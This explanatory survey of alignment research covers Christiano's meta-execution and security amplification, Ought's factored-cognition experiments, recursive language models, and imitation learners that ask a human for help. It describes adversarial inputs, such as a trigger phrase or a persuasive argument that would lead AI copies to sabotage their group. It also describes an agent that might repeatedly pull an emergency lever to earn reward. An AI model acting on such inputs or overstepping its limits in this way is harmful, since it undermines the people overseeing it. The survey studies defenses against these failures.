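Messages and agents do not change after they are created. If a copy asks for LIST to be sorted, it gets a pointer to a new, sorted message, and LIST still points to the original. When an agent answers a question, the system keeps the agent as it was and adds another that remembers the exchange. Other copies can then consult either one.

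Programmers call this style functional, and Christiano compared the design to the programming language Lisp. He preferred it because a program that changes stored data relies on expectations about who may change what. Suppose one copy sorts a list of names while another is using the original order as a record of who arrived first. If the first copy overwrites the list, it completes its own task but destroys the record the other needs. A would have to know all such expectations from the start, and they differ from program to program. In the functional design, a copy only has to work out which reply would be accurate and helpful.

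Christiano summarized meta-execution as annotated functional programming, plus a strong form of HCH, plus "a level of indirection". Liam Donovan, a reader puzzled by the last item, guessed that without indirection the copies would start from the user's question, whereas in meta-execution they start from the general question of what the agent should do next.

On this reading, the example with four numbers omits the indirection, because the first copy reads the user's question directly. In the full scheme, BLUE would refer to the question, and the copies would choose how to read it, perhaps one word at a time. Donovan asked whether HCH mainly adds ability and indirection mainly adds security. That division would fit Christiano's argument for security, which requires that no copy has to read the whole input.

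### Making harmful inputs harder to find

Voting helps against random failures. Christiano imagined that on one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. A large group of copies of him can outvote one such member. But if a clever argument could persuade him to sabotage the group, it would persuade every copy that read it. He called such an input an attack.

Security amplification means combining copies so that attacks on the group are harder to find than attacks on a single member. Christiano wanted each round to multiply the difficulty. If each round doubles it, thirty rounds make an attack about a billion times harder to find, but if each round only adds the original difficulty again, thirty rounds make it 31 times harder. As in iterated amplification, a distillation step between rounds would keep the computation required from growing exponentially. The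 procedure can remove weaknesses that came from the person, but not ones that the training introduces.

His simplest example is an agent that fails whenever it sees, or even thinks of, the phrase "not playing solitaire". Nobody knows about this flaw, so the phrase can't be filtered out. In meta-execution, the input arrives as a pointer to a list of characters. Some copies of the agent assemble characters into words. Others handle only meanings, such as "the claim that X has property Y", where Y points to "does not have property Z" and Z points to "is currently doing W". Together, the copies can work out what the sentence means without any of them reading it.

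The copies could also vary their wording at random, which would make it difficult to steer them into writing the phrase themselves. An attacker would have to create a situation in which they were likely to write it anyway, and Christiano expected this to be much harder than sending the phrase.

A misleading argument is harder to defuse, because somebody eventually has to judge it. Copies could check each step separately, by asking whether X follows from P and Q, and another copy could judge whether the record of their answers supports the conclusion. If one step is deceptive, a later round can divide it further. But an argument might convince a copy that reads it, a copy that reads the record of how others judged it, a copy that reads the record of that judgment, and so on without end. No number of rounds would protect against such an argument. Christiano found it hard to construct a false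 argument like this, and he wasn't sure that being persuaded by one would count as a mistake.

Some judgments can't be divided into smaller ones. A person may be so disturbed by a thought experiment about torture that they answer irrationally, without knowing why. Christiano suggested asking copies of the person about many random variants of the case and treating their reactions as evidence rather than as the final answer.

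### How short is short enough?

In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano tried to say what makes a question simple. He imagined choosing a question at random, using any of the methods that a well-meaning person might use. If μ(Q) is the probability of getting question Q, then its complexity is

k(Q) = −log μ(Q),

so an unusual question counts as complex. Half the time, the method is to choose a random question, divide it into N smaller ones, and take one of those at random. Suppose Q leads to a smaller question Q′, and let S be the total probability of all the questions that can lead to Q′. Then μ(Q′) is at least S/(2N). If μ(Q) is less than S/(2N), Q′ is more probable than Q and therefore simpler.

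The question "When did EVENT happen?" can come up when someone asks whether the event helped cause the Great Depression, or whether it was a result of the Spanish flu. With 16 smaller questions for each larger one, Q must have less than 1/32 of S. A copy that sees only the smaller question should therefore have very little idea which larger question it came from.

Suppose that the simplest attack on one person has complexity K, and that the group can divide every question of complexity K or more until all the pieces fall below K. Then no copy sees an attack, and a successful attack on the group has to be more complex than K. Christiano was sure that his definition of complexity was not the right one, and hoped to find a better definition.

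People could test whether the simplest questions are harmless. Christiano estimated that one person generating a question every 30 seconds would produce about 200,000 a year, and ten people would produce 2 million. If they looked for likely attacks instead of sampling at random, they might find them 10 to 1,000 times as often. He felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ random questions would contain no attack on a careful person who had been briefed about the dangers, but quite unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰. These limits allow only very short texts, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10⁸ possible two-word phrases and 10²⁸ possible seven-word phrases.

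### What people lose when they see only a part

Many human skills depend on seeing the whole task at once. In an example that Christiano credited to Wei Dai, a person can translate a French sentence but can't explain how, so she has no way to divide the task. Christiano proposed dividing it anyway, although no translator would then see the whole sentence and the translation would get worse. After enough rounds of division, the group might know no French and only be able to recommend consulting a dictionary.

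He called the person at the bottom of such a group an "impoverished overseer", able to respond only to the billion most common questions. Engineers could record her answers in a table and use it in her place. He hoped that enough lookups could still produce arbitrarily sophisticated behavior. The group would lack much knowledge, but it could learn when to rely on outside sources such as human translators. Relying on them brings back some of the danger, because outside sources can contain attacks.

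Christiano also thought that copies with tiny views could recognize what a picture shows. He tried a game in which two people argue about an image in front of a judge who can't see it. One says it shows a cat because it has pointed ears, then defends this by describing two lines that meet at 60 degrees, and so on. If they end up disagreeing about one pixel, the judge may look at that pixel. After three rounds, Christiano believed that the honest player could win quite easily. Even if he was right, the group would recognize cats by a procedure that people had worked out explicitly, which is not how a person recognizes a cat. The procedure would lack any common sense that goes into ordinary seeing.

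The loss of judgment matters more for safety than the loss of skill. Suppose one copy asks "What does the user want?" and gets a description of her values. It then asks which behavior is best according to those values. Each question is sensible on its own, but together they create the kind of goal-directed agent that imitation was supposed to avoid. Somebody who saw the whole process might notice this, but a copy that sees only one question has no reason to object.

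Christiano concluded that the people whose work the copies imitate would have to understand which ways of dividing a problem are dangerous, and that being sensible wouldn't be enough. The values of Meta(A) therefore depend on how the copies divide questions as well as on A's own values. In a note he later added to his original post, Christiano said he still found the general approach to security plausible, but that "it's now clear that meta-execution on its own can't work".

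### Ought's experiments with people

Meta-execution doesn't require a computer that can think, since people can take the place of the copies. Ought, a nonprofit research organization that Christiano donated to, studied whether people working this way can solve a complex problem when each of them knows very little about it. Ought called this "factored cognition."

Ought (2018) ran seven one-hour online sessions, each with seven to ten participants from OpenAI, MIRI and similar organizations. In most sessions, participants answered reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college admission test. They usually had 90 seconds for each contribution. A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took a group at least one or two hours, so the groups finished only a few.

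The short time limit made people rush frantically, and Ought decided it would be better to limit how much each person could read and write, perhaps to 400 characters. Ought found factored cognition "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", and suspected that the sessions hadn't yet reached the difficult part.

In the same year, Ought tried passing work along a chain instead of dividing it in a tree. *Solving math problems by relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes how 103 programmers took turns at mathematical programming problems that would have taken one of them 20 to 90 minutes alone. Each programmer worked for ten minutes, then left notes and code for the next. They attempted 40 problems over 48 hours of work and solved four. On one problem, 41 people took turns and none of them found a mistake in a single line of code in their ten minutes.

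A participant recalled that some problems came with ten pages of notes, which took the whole ten minutes to read. The participant made the most progress when a predecessor had left a small, separate job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Goldhaber and Evans had made no rigorous comparison, and players might have improved with practice, so the two concluded only that inexperienced players are probably less efficient in a relay than alone. The relay is also weak evidence about meta-execution, since every player could read the original problem.

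In March 2019 Ought switched from having participants divide up a task to having them divide up the job of judging someone else's answer. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains that judging is often easier, and that even moderately interesting tasks had needed enormous trees of subtasks. In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what a critic thought of a music album without reading the review. The judge could read at most 650 characters. Two experts who had read the whole review each proposed an answer, but one of them was trying to deceive the judge. Neither could misquote the text.

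The judge could ask the experts up to six questions. Each pair of replies went to a new judge, who decided in the same way which reply was honest. These trees also became too large. One was still unfinished after more than two months, during which 22 people worked on 195 assignments. Ought had expected good strategies to emerge from repeated play, but they didn't. It reported that it had not yet shown the method worked reliably.

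The most thorough experiment used shorter arguments. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) had experts read film reviews by Roger Ebert and write claims about them that were at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. Each expert then supported their claims, true or false, with subclaims and quotations. A second expert added quotations that counted against each claim. Each judge saw one step, such as a subclaim with its quotations, and estimated how likely the subclaim was to be true. If the combined estimate for any step was too low, Ought counted the whole claim as false.

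The main analysis covers 2,722 judgments and 49 claims, 24 of them true. In the table below, precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, and recall is the share of true claims that the judges accepted.

| What the judges' steps covered | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 100% | 8% | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 82% | 36% | 65% |
| The claim, subclaims and quotations | 91% | 42% | 69% |

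Ought concluded that judges who see single steps can tell some valid arguments from invalid ones, but that the method was brittle. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, so the result depended on the rules for combining their estimates, and Ought chose the rules behind this table after seeing the data. With other rules, accuracy on the longest arguments ranged from 55% to 67%, while rejecting every claim would have been right 51% of the time. The results don't show that adding subclaims helped, which is discouraging for a scheme that relies on deep trees, though an experiment with one to five steps per argument could hardly have shown this.

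The mistakes fit Christiano's worry about competence. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "rich kids" and "brats", but the critic meant these as insults to immature adults. This was clear from remarks scattered through the review, including one that a character had finished college, but not from any short quotation. Under one scoring rule, judges wrongly accepted nine claims. In eight of these cases, they failed to notice that necessary evidence was missing, which is especially hard to do without seeing the full text.

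When later asked who was still working on factored cognition, Ought's Andreas Stuhlmüller named Sam Bowman at New York University and Alex Gray at OpenAI. He also mentioned machine-learning methods that work in small coherent steps but are not called factored cognition.

### Language models that call themselves

Ought used people because the language models of the time were too weak. In 2019 it trained GPT-2 to divide questions, such as how many cells are in a certain frog, into steps, and the model's steps matched a person's 15% of the time. By 2025, models could divide problems well enough for researchers to build systems much like meta-execution, although the researchers were mostly trying to process long inputs or complete long tasks.

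*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a method that keeps a long prompt outside the model. The model writes short programs to inspect the prompt and calls itself on extracts, much as a copy of A follows a pointer to see part of an input. The method handled inputs more than ten times as long as the model could otherwise read. With GPT-5, it scored a median of 26% higher across the benchmarks than a system that compacts long inputs, and 13% higher than the coding tool Claude Code, at a comparable cost.

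These trees were shallow because, by default, a model called by the first one could not make recursive calls. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) reproduced the main experiments with two openly available models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. It also described how models can overthink, making redundant calls, breaking the required format and using far more text than they need.

Two other works come closer to Christiano's rules. In the formal model of *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026), a language model can mark part of its output as a call, which starts a separate computation that returns an answer. Similarly, in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), the running model sees only the text of its current subproblem, and the parent problem receives only the answer. This matches sending a message and seeing the reply in Christiano's scheme. But the model reads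 its subproblem in full, including any harmful instruction hidden there, whereas Christiano would have divided that text further.

A machine can work better when it sees less text at once. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) compared how models solve a problem alone and amid irrelevant text, and found that the extra text shortens their reasoning without any outward sign. But dividing a problem that a model can already solve may just waste effort. In *Select-Then-Decompose* (2025), a model that reasoned step by step in one reply got 93.2% right on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using about 400 tokens per problem. A method that planned subtasks and carried them out separately got 92.3% right and used about 2,440. Each subtask came with the original question and earlier results, so this method didn't have the advantage of showing the model less text.

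*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports the longest chain of small judgments. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The best models, working alone, usually managed five or six disks and failed with more. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. Meyerson and colleagues used a separate language model call for each move, gave it only the information needed for that move, and completed the 20-disk puzzle without an error. Relatively small models were sufficient.

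They achieved this by voting on every move. The system keeps asking for answers until one answer is k votes ahead of every other, and discards replies with signs of trouble, such as a broken format. If each vote is right with probability p, and all wrong votes agree with one another, the right answer wins with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

With p = 0.99 and a lead of three votes, about one move in 970,000 is wrong, so the chance of solving the whole puzzle is about 34%. A lead of four votes raises this to about 99%.

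This is strong evidence that a very long chain of small judgments can be reliable, provided someone has already found the right way to divide the task. Meyerson and colleagues took the division into moves as given. They described finding good divisions automatically as an open problem, and Ought's participants struggled with the same problem.

The voting also works only if the right answer to each step is more likely than any wrong one, so in Christiano's terms it amplifies reliability but not security. If a misleading message lowers p from 0.99 to 0.4, the formula gives the right answer a 40% chance of winning if the required lead is one vote, 23% if it is three, and 2% if it is ten.

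## A learner that asks the human when its models disagree

Cohen and colleagues designed an imitator that asks the human demonstrator when its models of her disagree, whereas a voting system uses disagreement among its copies only to pick a winner. Their design addresses small errors that grow once an imitator acts by itself. Earlier researchers had found remedies for this, but their guarantees apply only if the learner can start again after a failure.

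### How one mistake leads to others

Most of the earlier theory divides the learner's work into episodes of T steps. Suppose a cloned policy chooses a wrong action with probability ε in the situations the human visits. If a mistake had no effect on later steps, the policy would make about Tε mistakes per episode. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the number of mistakes can instead grow with the square of T, because the policy may choose wrongly at every step after its first mistake.

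With 100 steps and ε = 0.001, a policy makes 0.1 mistakes on average if one mistake doesn't lead to others. If the first mistake makes every later step a mistake too, the average is 4.9. With 1,000 steps, the averages are 1 and 368. In general, when the loss at each step is between 0 and 1, the extra loss over T steps is at most T²ε.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which trains a policy on the situations its own actions lead to.

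1. The human performs the task, and a first policy learns from the recordings.
2. That policy performs the task, and the human says what she would have done in each situation it reached.
3. The engineers add these answers to the recordings and train a new policy on the whole collection.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3, then keep the policy that does best in a final test.

If a policy errs with probability ε in the situations it reaches itself, its extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the human takes over straight afterwards. If a car drifts towards the kerb and a human could steer it back within a few steps, u is small, but if the car goes over a cliff, u may be as large as T, and the bound is T²ε again. Interactive training therefore helps most where people can recover from the machine's mistakes. In tests by Ross and colleagues,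 DAgger did better than earlier methods on both a racing game and Super Mario Bros.

### When the quadratic loss is real

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that behavioral cloning often need not do as badly on long tasks as many researchers had concluded from the T² bound. They analyzed cloning with its usual logarithmic loss and assumed realizability, meaning that the true demonstrator is among the models the learner considers. If the human always does the same thing in the same situation, and the learner uses one rule for all steps instead of a separate rule for each, the number of demonstrations needed for a given accuracy grows only in proportion to T.

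Their argument is that a policy and a predictable human follow the same path through an episode until they first differ, so the chance that they differ at least once is the same whichever of them is in control. Recordings of the human are therefore enough to estimate this chance, even though they don't show where the policy would go after a mistake. Training with the logarithmic loss makes the chance small at a rate that doesn't depend on the length of the episode. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that policies trained this way did no worse on longer episodes, after adjusting the rewards for length.

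Interactive training can't improve on this result in general, but it can still help if the learner has a separate rule for every step. The quadratic growth also returns when the human's behavior is partly random, so in the worst case a task ten times as long needs a hundred times as many demonstrations. Foster and colleagues showed that cloning can avoid this growth too if a condition similar to recoverability holds.

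Realizability is harder to defend for a human demonstrator, because nobody expects a program to represent a person exactly. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues studied what happens without it in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025). If the best policy a learner can represent differs slightly from the human's, measured over whole episodes, ordinary training may produce a policy that differs by about T times as much. They proved that every training score that adds up a separate loss for each step can have this problem, including the scores that interactive methods use. Other methods can avoid it in principle. But for one simple family of models, Rohatgi and colleagues showed that no efficient algorithm can keep the factor constant as T grows, if a standard cryptographic assumption holds.

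Errors can grow faster still when actions are continuous, such as the angle of a steering wheel. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a system that is stable under the expert's control. If each step multiplied a steering error by 1.1, an error of one millimeter would become about 14 meters after 100 steps. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations can prevent this. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) contrasts these results with milder results for discrete actions, and argues that changing the learning procedure alone can't solve the problem for continuous actions.

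### Why these methods need a fresh start

All these guarantees assume that the learner can attempt the task many times from a similar starting point. Cohen and colleagues compared this to a driving program that gets a new car after every crash. DAgger's guarantee applies to the policy that the engineers finally keep, and earlier policies may crash repeatedly while collecting the data used to train it.

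In some kinds of work, a program can't start over. In another example from Cohen and colleagues, a program imitates a sales representative who emails potential clients. If the program offends a client, the company can't restart the relationship. The company could train it on simulated clients, but Cohen and colleagues doubted that any simulation could predict what real clients would want.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses a simple example to show why a learner needs outside help when some errors are permanent. In one world, action *a* earns a reward of 1 at every step, while action *b* leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In another world, the effects are swapped. A learner that doesn't know which world it is in can't safely find out by experiment, and any fixed rule for choosing will do badly in at least one of the worlds.

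Kosoy called such a permanent bad state a trap. Episodes hide traps because either the learner returns to the start after each episode, or researchers compare its later performance with the best anyone could do from wherever it has ended up. By the second standard, a learner that has driven its only car off a cliff counts as performing optimally, because nobody could do better from there. Algorithms that explore at random eventually enter every trap they come across.

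### Which models count, and when to ask

The imitator of Cohen and colleagues has a single life, with no separate training phase. It starts with a list of possible models of the demonstrator, which may be infinite, and gives each model π a starting weight w(π). If h is everything that has happened so far, the posterior weight of π is proportional to

w(π) × ∏ π(aₖ | hₖ),

where the product covers only the steps k at which the human chose the action aₖ, and hₖ is what had happened before that step.

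Next it selects the top set, the models that it will treat as plausible. It ranks the models from heaviest to lightest and keeps the model in place n if

wₙ ≥ α × (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ),

where α is a small number that the designers choose. For each action a, it then finds the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives to that action, and takes the action itself with this probability:

P(takes a without asking) = min π(a | h).

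These minimums add up to less than one whenever the models disagree. The imitator uses what is left for a query, in which the human chooses the action. The probability of a query is

θ = 1 − Σ min π(a | h),

where the sum runs over all the actions.

Suppose a driver approaches an amber light and can either brake or drive on. Model A gives these actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, model B gives them 0.7 and 0.3, and model C predicts that she will always drive on. The models' weights are 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, and α is 0.05. Model B stays in the top set because 0.39 is more than 0.05 × 0.99, but model C drops out because 0.01 is less than 0.05 × 1. The imitator brakes with probability 0.7, drives on with probability 0.1 and asks with probability 0.2.

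The table follows the weights through two queries, assuming that the models make the same predictions at every amber light.

| | Weights of A, B and C | Top set | Brakes unasked | Drives on unasked | Asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 0.600, 0.390, 0.010 | A, B | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| After the imitator asks and she drives on | 0.321, 0.626, 0.053 | A, B, C | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| After it asks again and she brakes | 0.397, 0.603, 0 | A, B | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

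One surprising answer is enough to bring C back into the top set. The imitator then no longer brakes without permission, and it asks the human nine times in ten. When the human brakes, she does something to which C gave zero probability, so C's weight falls to zero permanently.

A more ordinary imitator would average the predictions of A and B according to their weights, so it would drive on with probability 0.18 and never ask. If A is the correct model, the human drives on only 10% of the time. With the asking imitator, the car drives on 12% of the time. In 10% of cases the imitator drives on alone, and in 2% it asks and the human drives on.

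The minimum has this effect because, as long as the correct model is in the top set, the imitator never takes an action on its own with a higher probability than the human would, so it never does anything the human would never do. Cohen and colleagues used this limit to prove that the imitator's behavior stays close to the human's under certain conditions, while its queries become rarer.

The same caution makes the imitator do some things less often than the human does. If B is the correct model, she drives on 30% of the time, but with the imitator in place the car drives on only 16% of the time. This matters more when the action is a precaution. Suppose a plant operator inspects a valve at random about once in 1,000 steps, and the top set also contains a model in which she never does. The imitator will not inspect the valve by itself. It asks her what to do about once in 1,000 steps, and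 she inspects the valve in about one in 1,000 of those queries, so inspections fall to about one in a million steps. This continues until she inspects the valve during a query.

The problem is much smaller if something visible prompts the inspection. If an alarm sounds, and one model assigns an inspection a probability of 0.99 while another assigns it 0.01, the imitator asks the human 98% of the time. The imitator therefore asks most often when its models disagree about what the human would usually do, and seldom asks about an action to which they all assign a low probability.

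This method is closer to what Arbital's page on reliable prediction proposed than to Christiano's counterfactual oversight, which consults the human at random. Asking when the models disagree may catch more of the decisions that the machine would get wrong. But the human has to choose the action herself, whereas under counterfactual oversight she could answer after the machine had acted. She might have an hour to answer a sales email but only about a second to decide whether to stop at an amber light. Her availability matters for as long as the imitator runs, because the probability of a query shrinks but need not reach zero.

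The designers also have to choose α. A smaller value keeps more models in the top set, which makes the imitator more cautious and more likely to ask the human. Cohen and colleagues advised setting α a few orders of magnitude below the correct model's starting weight. The designers have to estimate this weight because nobody knows which model is correct, and Cohen and colleagues couldn't offer general guidance for estimating it.

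### A travel agency with fussy clients

Cohen and colleagues illustrated the algorithm with a simulated travel agency, where the demonstrator recommends restaurants to three clients. For each request she makes four yes-or-no choices: whether the restaurant should offer many vegetarian dishes, have a Michelin star, serve unfamiliar local specialties, and look good on Instagram. She varies her choices from night to night because many clients like variety, and she couldn't write down the probabilities she uses.

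Each client wants each feature with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. A model of the demonstrator consists of twelve such probabilities, so there are 3¹² (531,441) models. The demonstrator always senses the correct probabilities. A client quits if the recommendations so far are more than 100 times as likely under some other set of probabilities as under the correct one. A client who always wants a Michelin star quits the first time a recommendation leaves it out.

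If all the models begin with equal weight, then for every feature, the top set includes models in which the client always wants it. The lowest probability across the top set is therefore zero for any recommendation that leaves out a feature. The only recommendation that the imitator can make alone includes all four features. It makes this recommendation with probability (1/3)⁴, or 1/81, and otherwise asks the human.

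An imitator that averaged the models would leave out the Michelin star a third of the time and could lose a client immediately. The imitator that asks for help can leave out a feature only after the demonstrator has left it out for that client, because the models in which the client always wants that feature keep some weight until then.

Cohen and colleagues set α to 10⁻¹⁴, so even very unlikely models could affect the imitator's behavior. After 1,000 steps of one run, they examined how likely the imitator was to offer the second client a restaurant with a Michelin star and a photogenic interior but neither of the other two features. The heaviest model assigned this combination a probability of 0.22. Another model in the top set assigned it 0.11, and the imitator used that figure, although this model had about a four-millionth of the heaviest model's weight.

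Each run lasted 32,768 steps. Over 20 runs with different random seeds, the imitator averaged 486.75 ± 52.63 queries per run, and no client ever quit. A client makes a request at three steps in eight on average, or about 12,300 times per run. At all other steps, every model predicts that the demonstrator will do nothing, so there is no disagreement to trigger a query. The imitator therefore queried the demonstrator on about 4% of requests.

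The simulation shows that the rule can save most of the demonstrator's time without losing clients if the list includes the correct model and an ordinary computer can keep track of every model on it. It doesn't test how well the rule handles the errors that make cloned drivers leave the road. Requests arrive at random, regardless of the imitator's earlier recommendations, so a poor recommendation can't lead it into unfamiliar situations.

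Realistic lists of models would be far longer. In theory, the list could contain every program that runs within a fixed time limit, with shorter programs getting larger weights. Cohen and colleagues pointed out that the imitator would still be computable with such a list, but a computable method can be much too slow to use.

### Earlier agents that asked for help

The idea of asking was much older, and Kosoy credited the name "ask for help" to 1997 work by Clouse. Cohen and colleagues also described several experiments with imitators that ask when they are likely to be wrong. Zhang and Cho (2017) trained a separate predictor of the imitator's errors and asked the demonstrator when the predicted error passed a threshold. Menda and colleagues (2019) handed control to the demonstrator when several imitators disagreed enough. Hoque and colleagues (2021) let the demonstrator keep control until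 the predicted error fell below a second, lower threshold, which led to fewer but longer interruptions. These systems worked well, but all the experiments used environments that restart.

Kosoy's delegative agent, which doesn't need restarts, is a reinforcement learner that can delegate any action to an advisor. It considers a finite number of hypotheses, each of which describes both the world and the advisor. At regular intervals it draws one at random according to its current beliefs and starts following the best plan for that hypothesis. Before each action, it delegates if, under any hypothesis it still considers, the advisor would have no chance of taking that action.

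Kosoy's proof requires a finite number of situations and an advisor that never enters a trap and always has at least a small chance of taking the best long-term action. Under these conditions, the agent's losses grow more slowly than the length of time it plans for. Ignoring constants that depend on factors like the number of hypotheses, an agent that plans about a million steps ahead loses the equivalent of about 32,000 steps of reward and delegates about 32 times.

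This agent can outperform its advisor, which an imitator isn't meant to do. But it treats anything the advisor might do as safe, however often it is done. If the plant operator pulls the emergency lever once in 1,000 steps, the agent may pull it at every step if that earns more reward. Kosoy's assumption about the advisor implies that pulling the lever is never a trap. Cohen and colleagues' imitator doesn't need that assumption, because it rarely takes actions that the human rarely takes.

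The minimum rule came from another reinforcement learner, which Cohen and Hutter described in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). That agent keeps a weighted list of models of the world. It takes the most likely models until their combined weight exceeds a chosen share of the total, perhaps 95%, then follows the plan with the best worst case among them. If one plan would earn 0.9 in one model and 0.1 in another, while a second plan would earn 0.5 in both, the agent chooses the second.

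A pessimistic agent has little reason to try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter gave it a mentor. At each step, the agent draws one model of the world and one of the mentor at random, according to their weights, and estimates how much reward the mentor would earn. It asks the mentor to act if this estimate exceeds its worst-case estimate of its own reward by more than a random margin. If the margin is drawn evenly between 0 and 2, and the two estimates are 0.8 and 0.5, the agent asks 15% of the time. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor while asking for help less and less often. They also proved that, with enough pessimism, it is unlikely to cause kinds of events that have never happened before.

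The pessimistic agent asks because the mentor might earn more reward, whereas the imitator asks because its models disagree about what the human would do. The pessimistic agent's safety comes mostly from its caution about the world, so it has to learn how the world works and what produces reward, while the imitator needs only a model of the human.

### Deciding what is unfamiliar

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, objected that methods based on weighted models need a list of models that includes the true one, or one close to it, and a practical way to update the weights. Their own agent decides whether to ask partly by measuring how far the current situation is from earlier ones in which it asked. They assumed that advice carries over to nearby situations. If the human chose an action in situation x′, using it in situation x changes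 the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L times the distance between x and x′, where L is a fixed number.

They judged the agent by its chance of avoiding catastrophe over its whole life, which is the product of its chances at each step. An agent that avoids catastrophe with probability 0.999 per step has only a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 steps. The agent's total error over its life therefore has to be small, not just its average error per step.

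Plaut and colleagues first proved that this is impossible in general. Even if the human can always avoid catastrophe, an agent that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause one in the worst case. Their positive result requires the human's policy to belong to a known class that is simple enough for a machine to learn if mistakes were harmless. Then the frequency of questions and the agent's risk beyond the human's both approach zero.

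*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that also have to earn reward. It compares the agent with a human who starts from the same place, so an agent that falls into a trap can't get credit for doing its best there. The agent never restarts and may never see the same situation twice. Over time, its average reward per step approaches the human's, and it asks for help less and less often.

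Similarity becomes a poor guide when a situation has many features. If n numbers describe the situation, the bound on lost reward over T steps grows in proportion to T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Ignoring constants, the bound over a million steps is about 32,000 if one number describes the situation and about 530,000 if it takes ten.

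## What the proofs of closeness to the demonstrator guarantee

Cohen and colleagues proved five theorems about their asking imitator, and none of the bounds gets worse as the number of features in a situation grows. But the conditions are demanding, and the constants are so large that the bounds rule out almost nothing in a run of realistic length.

### Five theorems

Let w be the weight that the imitator gives the true model of the demonstrator at the start, and let α be the cutoff that decides which models enter the top set. At each step the imitator asks the human with probability θ. With |A| possible actions, most of the bounds involve the number

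S = |A| × (24/w + 12) / α³.

If the true model is on the imitator's list, the following hold.

1. Queries become rare. However long the imitator runs, the expected sum of θ³ over all steps is at most S.
2. The true model stays in the top set for the whole run with probability at least 1 − α/w.
3. The imitator converges to the demonstrator. For each action, take the gap between the probability that the imitator takes it without asking and the probability that the human would take it, and add up these gaps at each step. If the true model stays in the top set, the expected sum of the cubes of these totals is at most S / (1 − α/w).
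4. Whole histories stay close. If the true model stays in the top set, the KL divergence over t steps, with the imitator as P, is at most ∛(S t²) / (1 − α/w)² − ln(1 − α/w).
5. Unlikely events stay unlikely. Let p be the probability that an event happens within t steps if the human acts throughout. Let q be the probability that it happens with the imitator acting and the true model always in the top set. With x = ∛(S t² / 27p), q is at most S t² / (27 [ln x − ln ln(1 + x)]³). For very small p, this is roughly S t² / (ln 1/p)³.

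A limit on the sum of cubes lets the imitator keep asking forever, but less and less often. If θ were 1/√t at step t, the cubes would add up to about 2.6, even though the imitator would ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps. If θ stayed at 0.1, the sum would grow by 0.001 at every step and eventually pass any limit.

The bound on the KL divergence also grows more slowly than the length of the run. Making the run a thousand times as long makes the bound only about a hundred times as large, so the average divergence per step goes to zero as the run gets longer.

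The theorems are useful only together. An imitator that always asked the human what to do would match the human perfectly, so closeness means little without a limit on queries. That limit would also be useless if the true model often dropped out of the top set.

### Why the proofs work

As long as the true model is in the top set, the probability that the imitator takes a given action without asking is at most the human's probability of taking it. Asking adds θ times the human's probability, so the total is at most (1 + θ) times the human's. At the amber light, where model A was correct and the imitator asked 20% of the time, the car drove on 12% of the time instead of 10%, which is exactly the maximum of 1.2 times as often. Over a whole run, the probability of any particular history is at most the human's probability multiplied by the (1 + θ) factors from every step.

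The next step is to show that the true model seldom drops out. Its weight can fall after a surprising answer, but on average the reciprocal of its weight doesn't rise. At the amber light, model A starts with a weight of 0.60, whose reciprocal is 1.667. If the imitator asks and the human brakes, the weight rises to 0.664 and the reciprocal falls to 1.506. If she drives on, the weight falls to 0.321 and the reciprocal rises to 3.117. She brakes 90% of the time, so the average reciprocal is 0.9 × 1.506 + 0.1 × 3.117 = 1.667, the same as at the start.

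A gambler who starts with $10 and plays only fair games, without borrowing, has at most a one in ten chance of ever reaching $100. In the same way, if the weight starts at w = 0.1, its reciprocal starts at 10 and has at most a one in ten chance of ever reaching 100, which is when the weight would have fallen to 0.01. In general, a weight that starts at w has at most an α/w chance of ever falling to α.

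Queries become rare because the human's answers tend to reduce disagreement among the models in the top set. When these models disagree, at least one of them is wrong, and each answer is evidence against the wrong ones. Cohen and colleagues first proved that the weighted average of the n heaviest models has a total squared error of at most 6/w + 3. A single model in the top set may be wrong by about 1/α times as much as such an average, which makes its squared error about 1/α² times as large. There can be about 1/α models in the top set, which gives the third factor of 1/α in S.

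The cube comes from how the imitator learns. If θ is the disagreement at a step, the proof limits the sum of θ² over the steps where the human answers. She answers with probability θ, so each step contributes θ × θ² = θ³ to the expected sum.

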